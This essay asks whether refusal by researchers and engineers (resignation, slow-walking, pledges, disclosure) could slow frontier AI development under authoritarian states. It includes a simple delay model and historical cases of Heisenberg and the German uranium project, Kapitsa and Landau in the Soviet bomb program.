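# Could refusal by technical workers constrain frontier AI development under authoritarian states?

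## How could refusal slow a state program, and how would we know that it had?

Labor-based restraint means limiting what a country or company builds, or how fast, through researchers and engineers who decline to do the work. Governments usually restrain a technology with laws, treaties or export controls. The idea of labor-based restraint is old in weapons research, where some scientists have quit bomb projects and others have declined to join. People inside AI companies now discuss it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them.

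The theory that refusal can slow a state program comes from the study of nonviolent resistance. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Gene Sharp (1990) argued that rulers draw all their power from the cooperation of the people they rule. Among the sources of that power Sharp listed "skills and knowledge", which is the one that matters for technology, because a dictator can't personally enrich uranium or train a language model. Sharp also argued that noncooperation thwarts a ruler in proportion to the number of people who refuse, the number of institutions that join them, and the ruler's dependence on both. Technical staff are few, so the case that their refusal matters rests on the ruler's dependence on them. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, made this point in his Nobel lecture by quoting Lord Zuckerman, a fellow campaigner against nuclear weapons, who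 put the technician rather than the field commander at the heart of the arms race (recounted in Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*).

In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a sympathetic review, Brian Martin (1989) questioned this dependence. He thought that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects left out most of what keeps people at work. Status, pay and skill divide workers from one another. Many benefit from the system they might oppose, and a ruler can easily answer the rest by appealing to nationalism. Martin also observed that a company usually has little trouble replacing workers who walk out. That is true of a factory, but it may or may not be true of a reactor group or an AI laboratory. Most of the disagreement about refusal is over that empirical question.

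In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned rather than contribute to what Coxon called a race to superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Sharp would classify the statement as protest and persuasion, since its signers could keep working, whereas Coxon's resignation is noncooperation because it withdrew labor.

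### Forms of refusal, and what a state can do about them

Refusal is a technically able person's decision not to do particular work. The definition requires ability because a program loses nothing when someone who could never have designed the device stays away.

Workers can refuse by declining to join a program, which leaves the least evidence because there are no records of people who never applied. They can also resign, which removes someone who already knows the work and leaves a departure date that historians can examine. Or they can stay employed and decline one task, such as a military contract.

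Slow-walking means staying in the job while deliberately doing less or worse work than one could. Scholars of bureaucracy know the behavior well, and Brehm and Gates study why officials work, shirk or sabotage in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*. Workers in ordinary workplaces do it too. Some of those in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of resistance to surveillance on the job, described "soldiering", an old word for slowing down on purpose. Disclosure means telling outsiders about a secret program, whether or not one leaves it. The program may lose no labor, and any effect would come from bringing in a legislature, a foreign government or the public.

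Collective refusal is many people refusing together, as in a strike, a pledge or a mass resignation. Sharp thought it almost essential, because a ruler can deal with unorganized subjects one at a time. But it is much easier to recommend than to do. The Reddit users in *It's Always a Losing Game* regularly urged one another to strike and take part in union activity, but few of the workers reported having done either.

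One attempt to get around this is a conditional pledge, which commits people to stop work only if a stated number of others also sign, so nobody has to go first. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have researchers at American and Chinese companies promise to leave capabilities work for a fixed number of months once enough of their peers had signed. They could take a sabbatical, walk out against company policy, or turn up and work only on safety. A website would publish a running count for each company under a code letter, so that signers could see how close they were to the threshold without revealing their names. The proposal's author was still asking researchers whether any version would be acceptable to them.

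A state, or a company working for one, can respond to refusal in three ways. One is coercion, which makes people work or stops them from leaving by threatening their liberty, safety, family or livelihood. It need not involve prison. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), a study of labor organizers in American technology companies, notes that whistleblowers often face surveillance or retaliation from former employers. Sharp doubted that threats could be enough, since rulers need more than grudging, outward compliance from the people who help them. His doubt seems better founded for research than for digging canals, because a supervisor can measure how much earth workers have moved but can't easily tell whether a physicist is withholding ideas.

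A state can compartmentalize a project so that each worker knows only what their task requires, and people can't refuse to build something they don't know they are building. It can also replace workers who refuse with willing people, another organization or machines, which in AI development may include the models themselves.

### Which states count as authoritarian

Our World in Data's *The "Regimes of the World" data* describes a standard classification that political scientists use. In a closed autocracy, citizens have no right to choose either the head of government or the legislature in multi-party elections. In an electoral autocracy, they vote in such elections but lack freedoms, such as those of association or expression, that would make the vote meaningful. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections. Liberal democracies also have equality before the law, individual and minority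 rights, and courts and legislatures that constrain the executive. "Authoritarian state" here means either kind of autocracy.

*Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), classifies China as a closed autocracy in 2025. It places the United States near the upper edge of the electoral democracies, after the country lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* reports this alongside other ratings. Freedom House still counts the country as free, with 81 points out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. The Center for Systemic Peace, which no longer updates its ratings every year, wrote in January 2025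 that the United States was no longer a democracy and stood "at the cusp of autocracy". Some academics reject such scores and others defend them. On most of these measures the United States is a weakened democracy, and the evidence doesn't justify treating it as an authoritarian state.

It belongs in the comparison for another reason. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, names the United States and China as the countries with the most sophisticated AI research by many measures, and notes that official policies in both favor innovation over governance. Two countries are building much the same technology with similarly trained people under very different governments. If refusal works in neither, the regime is probably not what decides the matter. (American frontier AI comes from private companies, so "state program" has to stretch there to cover work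 that a government funds, buys or could take over.)

Regime type is only a proxy for the conditions a refuser faces, such as whether a researcher can quit without risking arrest, talk to a reporter, or join an organization that the state doesn't control. A democracy can withhold some of these freedoms inside a secret laboratory, and an autocracy can allow a prized scientist considerable freedom. Sharp put the most weight on independent organizations, and held that where the state has broken or absorbed them, people mostly lose the capacity to resist together.

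### Telling refusal from failure

Refusal had an effect if the program stopped, slowed down or changed direction compared with what would have happened had the refusers done the work. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the answer is always an estimate. A missed deadline doesn't prove an effect, because the program might have missed it anyway. A program that finishes on schedule may still have lost time, if it would otherwise have finished early.

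It also matters whether refusal changes the state's program or only a company's. In 2018, Google backed away from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, under pressure from its employees. That changed Google's direction, but it restrained the state only if it also changed the Pentagon's.

Four causes other than refusal can also make a project late or make it fail. The scientists may have made a technical error, such as a wrong measurement that led them to pursue the wrong design. The program may have lacked resources such as ore, money, electricity or chips. Managers may have split the work among rival groups or backed the wrong one. And the program may have lost talent for reasons other than conscience, because the government expelled people, they fled, or a competitor paid better. This last cause is the easiest to confuse with refusal, since losing a scientist slows the work equally whatever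 the reason. But if a program fails because the state drove out its physicists, the state caused the failure. That failure shows that programs need skilled people, but not whether skilled people will refuse to work.

A convincing case that refusal slowed a state program must show that someone with skills the program needed had a real chance to use them there and deliberately held back. It must also show that, as a result, some work went undone or was done late or less well, and that the rest of the program was waiting for that work. Most claims fail on this last point. If a reactor project has no uranium for two years, half its theorists can resign in the first year without delaying completion much, provided the managers replace them before the uranium arrives.

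The second link is hardest to establish for slow-walking, which looks from outside exactly like incompetence or bad luck. Testimony is of limited help because people who slow their work have good reason to hide it while the regime lasts, and those who worked hard for the regime have good reason to claim they did the same after it falls. Records written before anyone knew the outcome deserve much more weight than memoirs.

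In frontier AI, it is also hard to tell whether computing power or research staff produced the progress, because the two have grown together for years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes this point about existing estimates of the returns to research effort. It adds that the usual proxies for research labor are poor, because a narrow definition of the field misses people in neighboring fields who also advance it, and a broad one counts people who don't. Even if a modest walkout at an AI company slowed progress, the effect could be too small to detect given this uncertainty.

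### A simple model of delay

Some arithmetic helps to show how large an effect to look for. Call the people whose skills a program needs and can't quickly replace its critical staff. Suppose a fraction *r* of them refuses, and the program manages to replace a share *s* of the work they would have done. With the original labor set at 1, the labor that remains is

*L* = 1 − *r*(1 − *s*)

and the program then runs at a speed of *L*^*a*, where full speed is 1 and the exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly progress depends on labor. At *a* = 1, losing a tenth of the labor costs a tenth of the speed. At *a* = 0 people make no difference.

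If three in ten of the critical staff on a 24-month project refuse (*r* = 0.3), managers replace half of the lost work (*s* = 0.5), and *a* is 0.5, then *L* = 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The square root of 0.85 is about 0.92, so the project runs at about 92% of its normal speed and takes about 26 months, two months longer than it otherwise would. If managers replace none of the lost work, *L* is 0.7, the speed is about 84% of normal, and the project takes about 28.7 months.

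The value 0.5 is a guess, but there is support for an exponent below 1. Research seldom speeds up in proportion to the number of people working on it, because they duplicate one another's work. Economists call this stepping on toes, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes it in a model of AI progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also uses an exponent of one half, but for computing power, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses a higher exponent for labor, about 0.8. It relies on a textbook result that, under certain assumptions, an input's exponent equals its share of what the industry earns, and American research and development organizations spent about 80 percent of their value added on pay in 2017. The same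 method would give a far lower exponent for a laboratory that spends most of its money on chips.

The choice of *a* matters about as much as replacement does. These are the lengths of the 24-month project when 30 percent of the critical staff refuse:

| Exponent *a* | Half the lost work replaced | None replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24.8 months | 25.8 months |
| 0.5 | 26.0 months | 28.7 months |
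| 0.8 | 27.3 months | 31.9 months |
| 1.0 | 28.2 months | 34.3 months |

One commenter on the LessWrong pledge proposal worried that AI capabilities might depend more on the amount of resources than on the researchers. The model's top row represents that case, and there a walkout delays the program by less than two months even if nobody who leaves is replaced.

Replacement also limits how long refusal can delay a project. If a state can always replace half of the lost work, then at *a* = 0.5 even a refusal by all the critical staff extends a 24-month project only to about 34 months. The delay also depends on how quickly the state replaces people. If 30 percent of the critical staff leave and managers take six months to find and train substitutes, after which the project runs as before, the total delay is about one month.

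The model holds *a* fixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula in which people and computing power may be substitutes or complements. If they are complements, neither is much use without the other, so labor matters more as it grows scarcer and the table understates the effect of a very large walkout. If they are substitutes, the table overstates it. The model also omits disclosure and any refusal that changes what a program builds without changing its pace.

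The calculation's biggest omission is that it treats critical staff as interchangeable. In a program with a thousand of them, it puts the delay from one unreplaced resignation at about nine hours over two years. That may be fair for most of the thousand, but it is far too low for the only person who understands why the design works, or for a leader whose departure persuades others to go or leaves rival groups with nobody to settle their quarrels. A program may also run better without a chief who was holding it back. When only a few people refuse, a historian therefore has to ask who they were and what they alone could do.

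## Did German physicists keep the atomic bomb from Hitler?

Werner Heisenberg probably did not keep the atomic bomb from Hitler, but he is the best-known candidate for a refuser whose work nobody else could have done. He was a Nobel laureate in physics and, according to the historian Mark Walker in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), one of the most important scientists in Germany's wartime uranium research. Germany never built an atomic bomb, and the journalist Thomas Powers credited Heisenberg for this in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). Powers wrote that Heisenberg had done more than stand aside and let the project die: "He killed it." Powers had more evidence for this claim than his critics sometimes allow.

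### What the uranium project achieved

In the winter of 1938–39 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, with help from the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps this reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled. A bomb can use either uranium 235 or plutonium. Uranium 235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium, which physicists then called element 94, forms inside a running reactor.

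The German army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, took charge of the research when the war began. For two years a few dozen scientists tried to separate uranium isotopes and experimented with model reactors, as Walker recounts in an overview for the Deutsches Museum. They made modest progress, and Germany seemed to need no new weapon while it was winning quickly. After the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, Army Ordnance decided that uranium could not influence the outcome of the war and passed the project to a civilian agency, the Reich Research Council.

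The scientists now had to find new backers, partly because anyone who lost his place in the project might have to go to the front. The army had already conscripted Paul Müller, one of the young theorists, who was dead by the spring of 1942. In February 1942 Heisenberg told political leaders that uranium 235 and element 94 would make explosives "of utterly unimaginable effect". He didn't promise a bomb in time for the war, but he argued that the Americans were probably working on one and that Germany should therefore continue. The speech is evidence against the view that he was trying to keep the idea of a bomb from the regime. It won support for the research, including from the armaments minister, Albert Speer.

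Speer's support did not extend to an industrial effort. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), he was convinced by June 1942 that Germany could not develop a bomb, and he put the money into the V-2 rocket instead. The paper cites an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime nuclear budget. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks, and the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, cost 2 billion dollars and had about 125,000 workers at its peak.

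Germany and the United States were roughly level in the physics until mid-1942. That spring, Heisenberg and a colleague in Leipzig built a pile of uranium and heavy water that multiplied the neutrons they fed into it. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago reached the same stage a month or two later and had a self-sustaining reactor by December, but the Germans never got one running. Germany produced about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the whole war, while a single American test reactor at Oak Ridge held 100,000 kilograms.

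Popp and colleagues also compared German resources with what the Manhattan Project used, and concluded that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb even if it had tried. A few plutonium bombs were just conceivable, but only if a large project had started by about mid-1940. If this is right, nothing Heisenberg told officials in 1942 can have kept a bomb from Hitler, because it was already too late to build one. Physicists could have made a difference only by holding back in 1940. But in that year Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, volunteered to the army the idea of making an explosive from element 93, which a reactor produces. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), ask why he did so if he opposed a bomb on principle.

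### From Farm Hall to *Heisenberg's War*

The claim that German physicists deliberately withheld the bomb began while some of them were in captivity. After Germany's defeat, the British held ten scientists, including Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and Hahn, at an English country house called Farm Hall and recorded them with hidden microphones. On the evening of 6 August 1945, after the prisoners heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Weizsäcker said that Germany had no bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he didn't believe it. Weizsäcker also said that they had all been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war, which would have left them little to refuse.

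Heisenberg was more ambiguous. He said he had been glad, "at the bottom of my heart", that they were working on a reactor and not a bomb. He also said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. He may have meant only that nobody dared to commit so many workers in wartime to something so uncertain, though out of context the phrase sounds like a moral objection to the weapon. Erich Bagge, one of the younger prisoners, told another that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd: "That may be so in his case, but not for all of us."

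Within two days the group had agreed on a memorandum saying that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the means available in Germany. Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had done no uranium research, later called the prisoners' shared account the *Lesart*, or "version". In a 1959 letter, which Bernstein and Cassidy print, he recalled that Weizsäcker had led the discussions that produced it, that Heisenberg had mostly kept silent, and that he himself had heard no ethical argument. Historians often cite this letter against the claim that the physicists had moral reasons for not building a bomb. Yet Laue had given a moral reason himself in a letter to his son on 7 August 1945, the day after Hiroshima, which Walker also quotes. He wrote that nobody had believed in a bomb in the near future, and that "basically none of us" had wanted to place such a weapon in Hitler's hands.

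The journalist Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), which drew on interviews with Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, popularized the story that German physicists conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. Ryan Dahn's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) recounts that Jungk later admitted the two physicists had misled him and called the book an example of "the temptation of wishful thinking in history". Heisenberg had never claimed as much as Jungk did. In a November 1956 letter, included in *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, he praised the book but denied having belonged to any resistance, and said he felt ashamed before the friends who had died trying to overthrow Hitler.

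In *Heisenberg's War*, Powers attributed the obstruction to Heisenberg rather than to a conspiracy. He argued that Heisenberg exaggerated the difficulty of a bomb and kept what he knew about building one from officials and from his own colleagues. Some of Powers's evidence dates from the war, which counts in its favor. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he listed three informants who had told the Allies that the physicists were holding the work back. One of them, Erwin Respondek, reported in May 1943 that the Berlin group "purposely raised 'difficulties'" to slow the project.

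Two other facts fit the theory. Bagge wrote in his diary at Farm Hall that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to help separate uranium 235, a complaint he removed when he published the diary in 1957. Popp and colleagues note that Heisenberg, with Weizsäcker's help, blocked a plan to bring Niels Bohr's cyclotron from Copenhagen to Germany. A cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, was then the only means of making even a trace of plutonium to study. Blocking the plan is the closest thing to sabotage in the record, though Heisenberg may have done it to protect Bohr's institute.

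Rudolf Peierls, a former student of Heisenberg's who worked on the Allied bomb, reviewed Powers's book for The New York Review of Books in 1993 and was not persuaded. Fritz Houtermans, another of the three informants, was not a member of the project and had reported that many physicists were working on a bomb when none were, so Peierls saw no reason to trust him about Heisenberg's delaying tactics. Peierls also thought Heisenberg's pessimism was sincere. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg dismissed the news from Hiroshima as a bluff and was apparently the last to accept it, which Peierls thought unlikely behavior for a man who had spent years hiding that a bomb was practicable.

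Most historians now accept Walker's conclusion, first published in a 1989 book, that German scientists did not conspire to prevent a bomb. Walker argued that Nazi officials and scientists alike believed nobody could build nuclear weapons in time for a war they expected to win soon. Historians generally took the Farm Hall transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, as confirmation. Max Perutz, reviewing the transcripts in *War on Heisenberg* (1993), thought they finally settled whether the Germans had been unwilling or unable to build a bomb.

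The Farm Hall transcripts can't settle whether the physicists deliberately held back. British staff transcribed only what they thought useful to intelligence, mostly technical talk, and summarized other conversations. They then resurfaced and reused the disks, so nobody can check the wording or hear whether a remark was bitter or joking. Only a few passages survive in German, so a question of motive may depend on how a translator rendered "want". Even a perfect recording would only preserve what frightened men said in the days after they learned that their rivals had beaten them, when they were already having to consider how to explain themselves to Germans and to the Allies.

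### Did they know how a bomb works?

The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg would certainly have built a bomb if he could, but had misunderstood the physics since 1940. If Rose is right, Heisenberg couldn't have withheld the knowledge needed to build a bomb, because he didn't have it. The dispute is mainly about the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium 235 that sustains a chain reaction. Building a bomb would be a huge industrial project if the critical mass were some kilograms, and hopeless if it were many tons.

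On the night of Hiroshima, Heisenberg estimated for Hahn how big a uranium bomb would have to be. Each fission releases about two neutrons, so it takes about 80 doublings to split the roughly 10²⁴ nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. He assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimeters between collisions, each time in a random direction. A particle that takes *n* random steps typically ends up √*n* steps from where it started, so after 80 steps the neutron is about 6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimeters away. Heisenberg took this as the bomb's radius and put its weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a uranium sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry.

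Heisenberg's method was wrong as well as his arithmetic. As Peierls explained, Heisenberg had required a neutron to stay inside the uranium for the whole series of collisions, but a chain reaction only needs each neutron to produce one more, on average, before it escapes. Eight days later, Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture in which he did a proper calculation and got a radius of 6.2 centimeters, equivalent to about 19 kilograms of uranium.

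Rose held that the bad calculation dated from 1940 and had misled the project ever since, and he repeated this in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, checked his claim against the report that Heisenberg wrote for the army in 1939–40. Heisenberg had used a ratio that compares the neutrons leaking out of the uranium with those supplied by a separate neutron source. Rose mistook the neutrons from the separate source for neutrons from fission inside the uranium, and his claim of a blunder depended on that misreading. Meyer and Schwarz found that Heisenberg already knew an explosive needed nearly pure uranium 235. The elements of a rough estimate of the critical mass were also scattered through the report, but he never combined them. This agrees with what he told Hahn before attempting the calculation,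 "quite honestly I have never worked it out".

Popp and colleagues make this omission the center of their explanation. In March 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, both refugees in Britain, took a few days to write a memorandum on how a uranium bomb would work, which gave the British government something to act on. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent, and nobody in authority asked for one. Walker thinks the Germans did try, in the sense that they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply and say that Germany never began a bomb program.

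Popp and colleagues' account comes closer than Powers's to a refusal that could have mattered. In 1940 a large program needed a short piece of theory that only a few people in Germany could have supplied, and they didn't supply it. But there is no evidence that they withheld it deliberately. Popp and colleagues ask whether the physicists were keeping their distance from a brutal regime, and answer that "we will never know". The reason Heisenberg gave Hahn was that he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium 235. Most likely, he saw no prospect of a bomb during the war, was relieved, and had no reason to look further, so he never had to decide whether to build one.

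### The Copenhagen meeting

In September 1941 Heisenberg and Weizsäcker visited Bohr, Heisenberg's old mentor, in occupied Copenhagen. Heisenberg wrote to Jungk in January 1957 that he had asked Bohr whether physicists ought to work on uranium in wartime, and then whether physicists on both sides might agree not to attempt a bomb. Bohr thought such a pact hopeless. Heisenberg warned Jungk that he might be misremembering. He also conceded that the pact would have helped Hitler, since the Americans were far better placed to build a bomb.

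Heisenberg argued in the letter that physicists had influence over the government because a bomb was possible but enormously difficult. Had it been impossible, he wrote, the problem would not have arisen, and had it been easy, physicists could not have prevented it. As it was, they could honestly tell officials either that a bomb would come too late or that a supreme effort might produce one in time. Experts can refuse in this way without resigning or lying, by choosing which possibility to emphasize. Like slow-walking, this kind of refusal is nearly impossible to detect, in this case because it looks like honest pessimism.

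Bohr remembered the meeting differently. In an unsent draft letter, reproduced in Rollins College's *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, he wrote that Heisenberg had expressed certainty of a German victory and had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* (2002) urges caution here too, because Bohr wrote all his drafts at least sixteen years after the meeting. The only document from the week of the meeting is Heisenberg's letter to his wife, which Powers introduced in The New York Review of Books in 2003. Heisenberg, who expected censors to read his mail, didn't mention a bomb in it, but he wrote that in political conversations it fell to him to defend "our system".

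Walker thinks Heisenberg told Bohr about the German work hoping to learn how far the Americans had got, because he and Weizsäcker feared American bombs falling on Germany. This explanation fits the state of the project in 1941, and Heisenberg and Weizsäcker's conduct on other trips abroad, better than a peace mission does. But even if Heisenberg did propose a pact, nobody accepted it, and he went home and carried on working. The physicist and historian Gerald Holton wrote in 2002 that the meeting had no effect on history beyond changing an old friendship.

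### The scientists Germany drove out

The evidence that Germany lost scientific talent before the war is much firmer. In April 1933 the new government began to dismiss Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities, and many of the dismissed scientists emigrated. Heisenberg told Jungk that excellent physicists had left, that the government had neglected the laboratories, and that gifted young people had gone into other professions.

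In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) measured how such losses affected research. It is normally hard to tell whether good scientists make a department productive or a productive department attracts good scientists. But the government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, so some departments lost many people and others none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Allied bombing later destroyed buildings and equipment in a similarly arbitrary way. Waldinger found that losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), and that the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect faded.

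By this measure, people mattered about four times as much as buildings. In a summary for the LSE, Waldinger adds that losing the best scientists was especially harmful. He also warns that research now depends much more on expensive equipment. His figures describe academic science and can't be converted into months of delay to a bomb, especially in a country that also lacked the uranium, heavy water and factories.

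The state drove these people out, so their loss was not a refusal to work. The first dismissals came more than five years before the discovery of fission, so those dismissed in 1933 cannot have been refusing to build an atomic bomb. Some of them were willing to work on one for another government. Frisch, who lost his post at Hamburg in 1933, helped write the Frisch–Peierls memorandum in Birmingham, and it had no German equivalent.

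## What happened to scientists who refused Stalin and Saddam Hussein, and to the programs they left?

Most scientists who openly refused Stalin or Saddam Hussein were punished, and both governments found other people to do the work. The consequences varied widely. Pyotr Kapitsa lost his institute and spent years in disgrace, Lev Landau got out of weapons work with one polite conversation at a ministry, and Hussain al-Shahristani was tortured and spent eleven years in prison. There is no good evidence that any of them delayed a weapon, though Landau probably could have delayed one.

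### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Kapitsa was a physicist who had worked at Cambridge for thirteen years when the Soviet government stopped him from leaving during a visit home in 1934. The government built him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment. By 1945 he also ran a government department for the oxygen industry and held the country's highest civilian honor. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build an atomic bomb as fast as possible. Its chairman was Lavrenti Beria, the longtime head of the secret police, and its nine members included only two scientists, Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director.

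On 3 October 1945, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to complain about Beria's treatment of scientists and ask to leave the bomb project. He asked again on 25 November, in a letter that compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but doesn't understand the score, and he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, described both letters in a 1990 essay for The New York Review of Books. In December Stalin released Kapitsa from the project but left him in charge of oxygen production.

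Kapitsa denied that this was a matter of principle, though many people later took it for a moral stand against nuclear weapons. He told the American physicist Herbert York that once the United States had the bomb, his own country "would have to have it too", as David Joravsky recounted in The New York Review of Books in 1985. His complaint, he told York, was that officials had given his institute an unsuitable part of the work. According to Holloway, the story of a moral stand began with Beria, who reacted to the letter by spreading a rumor that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb. *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza*, a short biography on a Russian Academy of Sciences website, says more carefully that he refused to work on nuclear weapons "under Beria".

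In *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (1991), the historian Aleksei Kozhevnikov doubts that Kapitsa meant to resign. The November letter is largely a plan for running the project better. Kapitsa wanted a single plan under a single leader, a search for a quicker and cheaper route than the American one, and a rule that administrators' orders needed a scientist's signature. He complained of feeling responsible for everything while having "no power to do things my way". He also wrote that leaders should be chosen for what they had accomplished rather than what they promised, a common criticism of Kurchatov. Kozhevnikov suggests that Kapitsa threatened to resign to gain more power, and that Stalin took the threat literally.

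Kapitsa's later conduct supports the view that his quarrel was mainly about management and his own place in the project. While in disgrace, he worked on energy beams for use against aircraft and missiles, and tried to interest politicians in the military value of his research. He refused military work again under Khrushchev, but as Khrushchev remembered it, Kapitsa's reason was that secrecy would stop him from publishing. He still refused to work for Stalin, but Stalin could probably have kept him by giving him more authority, which would not have worked on someone who objected to the bomb itself.

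Beria asked Stalin for permission to arrest Kapitsa, and Stalin replied, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." The government removed Kapitsa over several months, officially because of his oxygen work. In April 1946 a state commission reviewed his latest oxygen machine and found only slight defects. The government then ordered a wider review and added three engineers whom Kapitsa considered his opponents, and this time the commission preferred German equipment. On 17 August the government dismissed him from both the oxygen department and his institute. Kozhevnikov found no document proving that Beria arranged this, but thinks it likely.

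Kapitsa moved to his country house and set up a small laboratory there. He taught at Moscow University until he lost that job too, apparently for missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. His situation improved in August 1953, after Stalin's death and Beria's arrest, and he got his institute back in January 1955.

The bomb project continued without Kapitsa and tested its first weapon in August 1949, about two years later than Kurchatov had originally promised. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway attributes the trouble to plutonium production and uranium enrichment. Engineers had to shut the first production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. In August 1945, nobody knew where the Soviet Union would get its uranium, either. Kurchatov estimated that the hundred tons of uranium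 oxide Soviet scientists found hidden in a German town saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Nobody has attributed an effect of that size to Kapitsa's departure.

Kapitsa's departure may even have made the project easier to run. He had objected to following the Americans, and the first Soviet bomb followed an American plutonium design supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the head of the weapons laboratory, chose that design because it was the fastest option. The state also kept Kapitsa's institute. Anatoly Aleksandrov became its director, and Landau's group of theorists there later did calculations for the hydrogen bomb.

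### Landau's reluctant work

Landau, who later won a Nobel Prize, was one of the best theoretical physicists in the Soviet Union. In April 1938 the secret police arrested him and two other physicists, Moisei Koretz and Yuri Rumer. That month Landau and Koretz had written a leaflet accusing the government of ruling for a narrow group rather than for working people, according to *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)* (2015). Kapitsa wrote to Stalin on Landau's behalf the day Landau was arrested. The police released Landau from prison a year later, after Kapitsa gave Beria a written guarantee of his behavior. Landau therefore had good reason not to refuse when the bomb project began, and Kapitsa was about to fall from favor.

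In the first half of 1946, Landau headed the theory group at one of the Soviet atomic project's new institutes, and he came in every week until 1958 (*The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory*, 2012). Kiselev studied the project's archives and concluded that Landau did important work on reactor theory and on the calculations for the first atomic and hydrogen bombs (*L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project*, 2008). The state gave Landau two Stalin Prizes and made him a Hero of Socialist Labor.

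In private he talked about the work very differently. The KGB had informers among his friends and microphones around him, and in December 1957 it reported what it had learned to the Communist Party leadership. According to an unverified English translation of the KGB's report, *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957), Landau was determined in 1952 to do as little as possible on an important task for the nuclear weapons ministry. He said that a reasonable person should keep well away from such work, but should refuse it "very carefully". In January 1953, during Stalin's last campaign against Jews, he told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish. "The classified projects give me some influence," he explained.

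This sounds like slow-walking, and the evidence is unusually good because informers wrote down Landau's words within days or months, not decades later. But the work his group produced in those years doesn't fit that explanation. To develop the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, the *Sloyka*, or layer cake, physicists had to simulate its explosion numerically in small time steps. The old methods would have taken years, and they had months. *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019), a blog post that quotes a biography of the bomb designer Andrei Sakharov, describes what happened next.

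Landau's group devised a faster method and, while doing so, noticed that the calculations could become unstable, with small errors growing at each step until the result had nothing to do with the real explosion. The group found a way to prevent this. A backup group under the mathematician Andrei Tikhonov denied that the problem existed. The two sides argued for several days in front of Mstislav Keldysh, a senior mathematician. On his advice, the general in charge of weapons development ruled for Landau's group, whose method Tikhonov's group then adopted.

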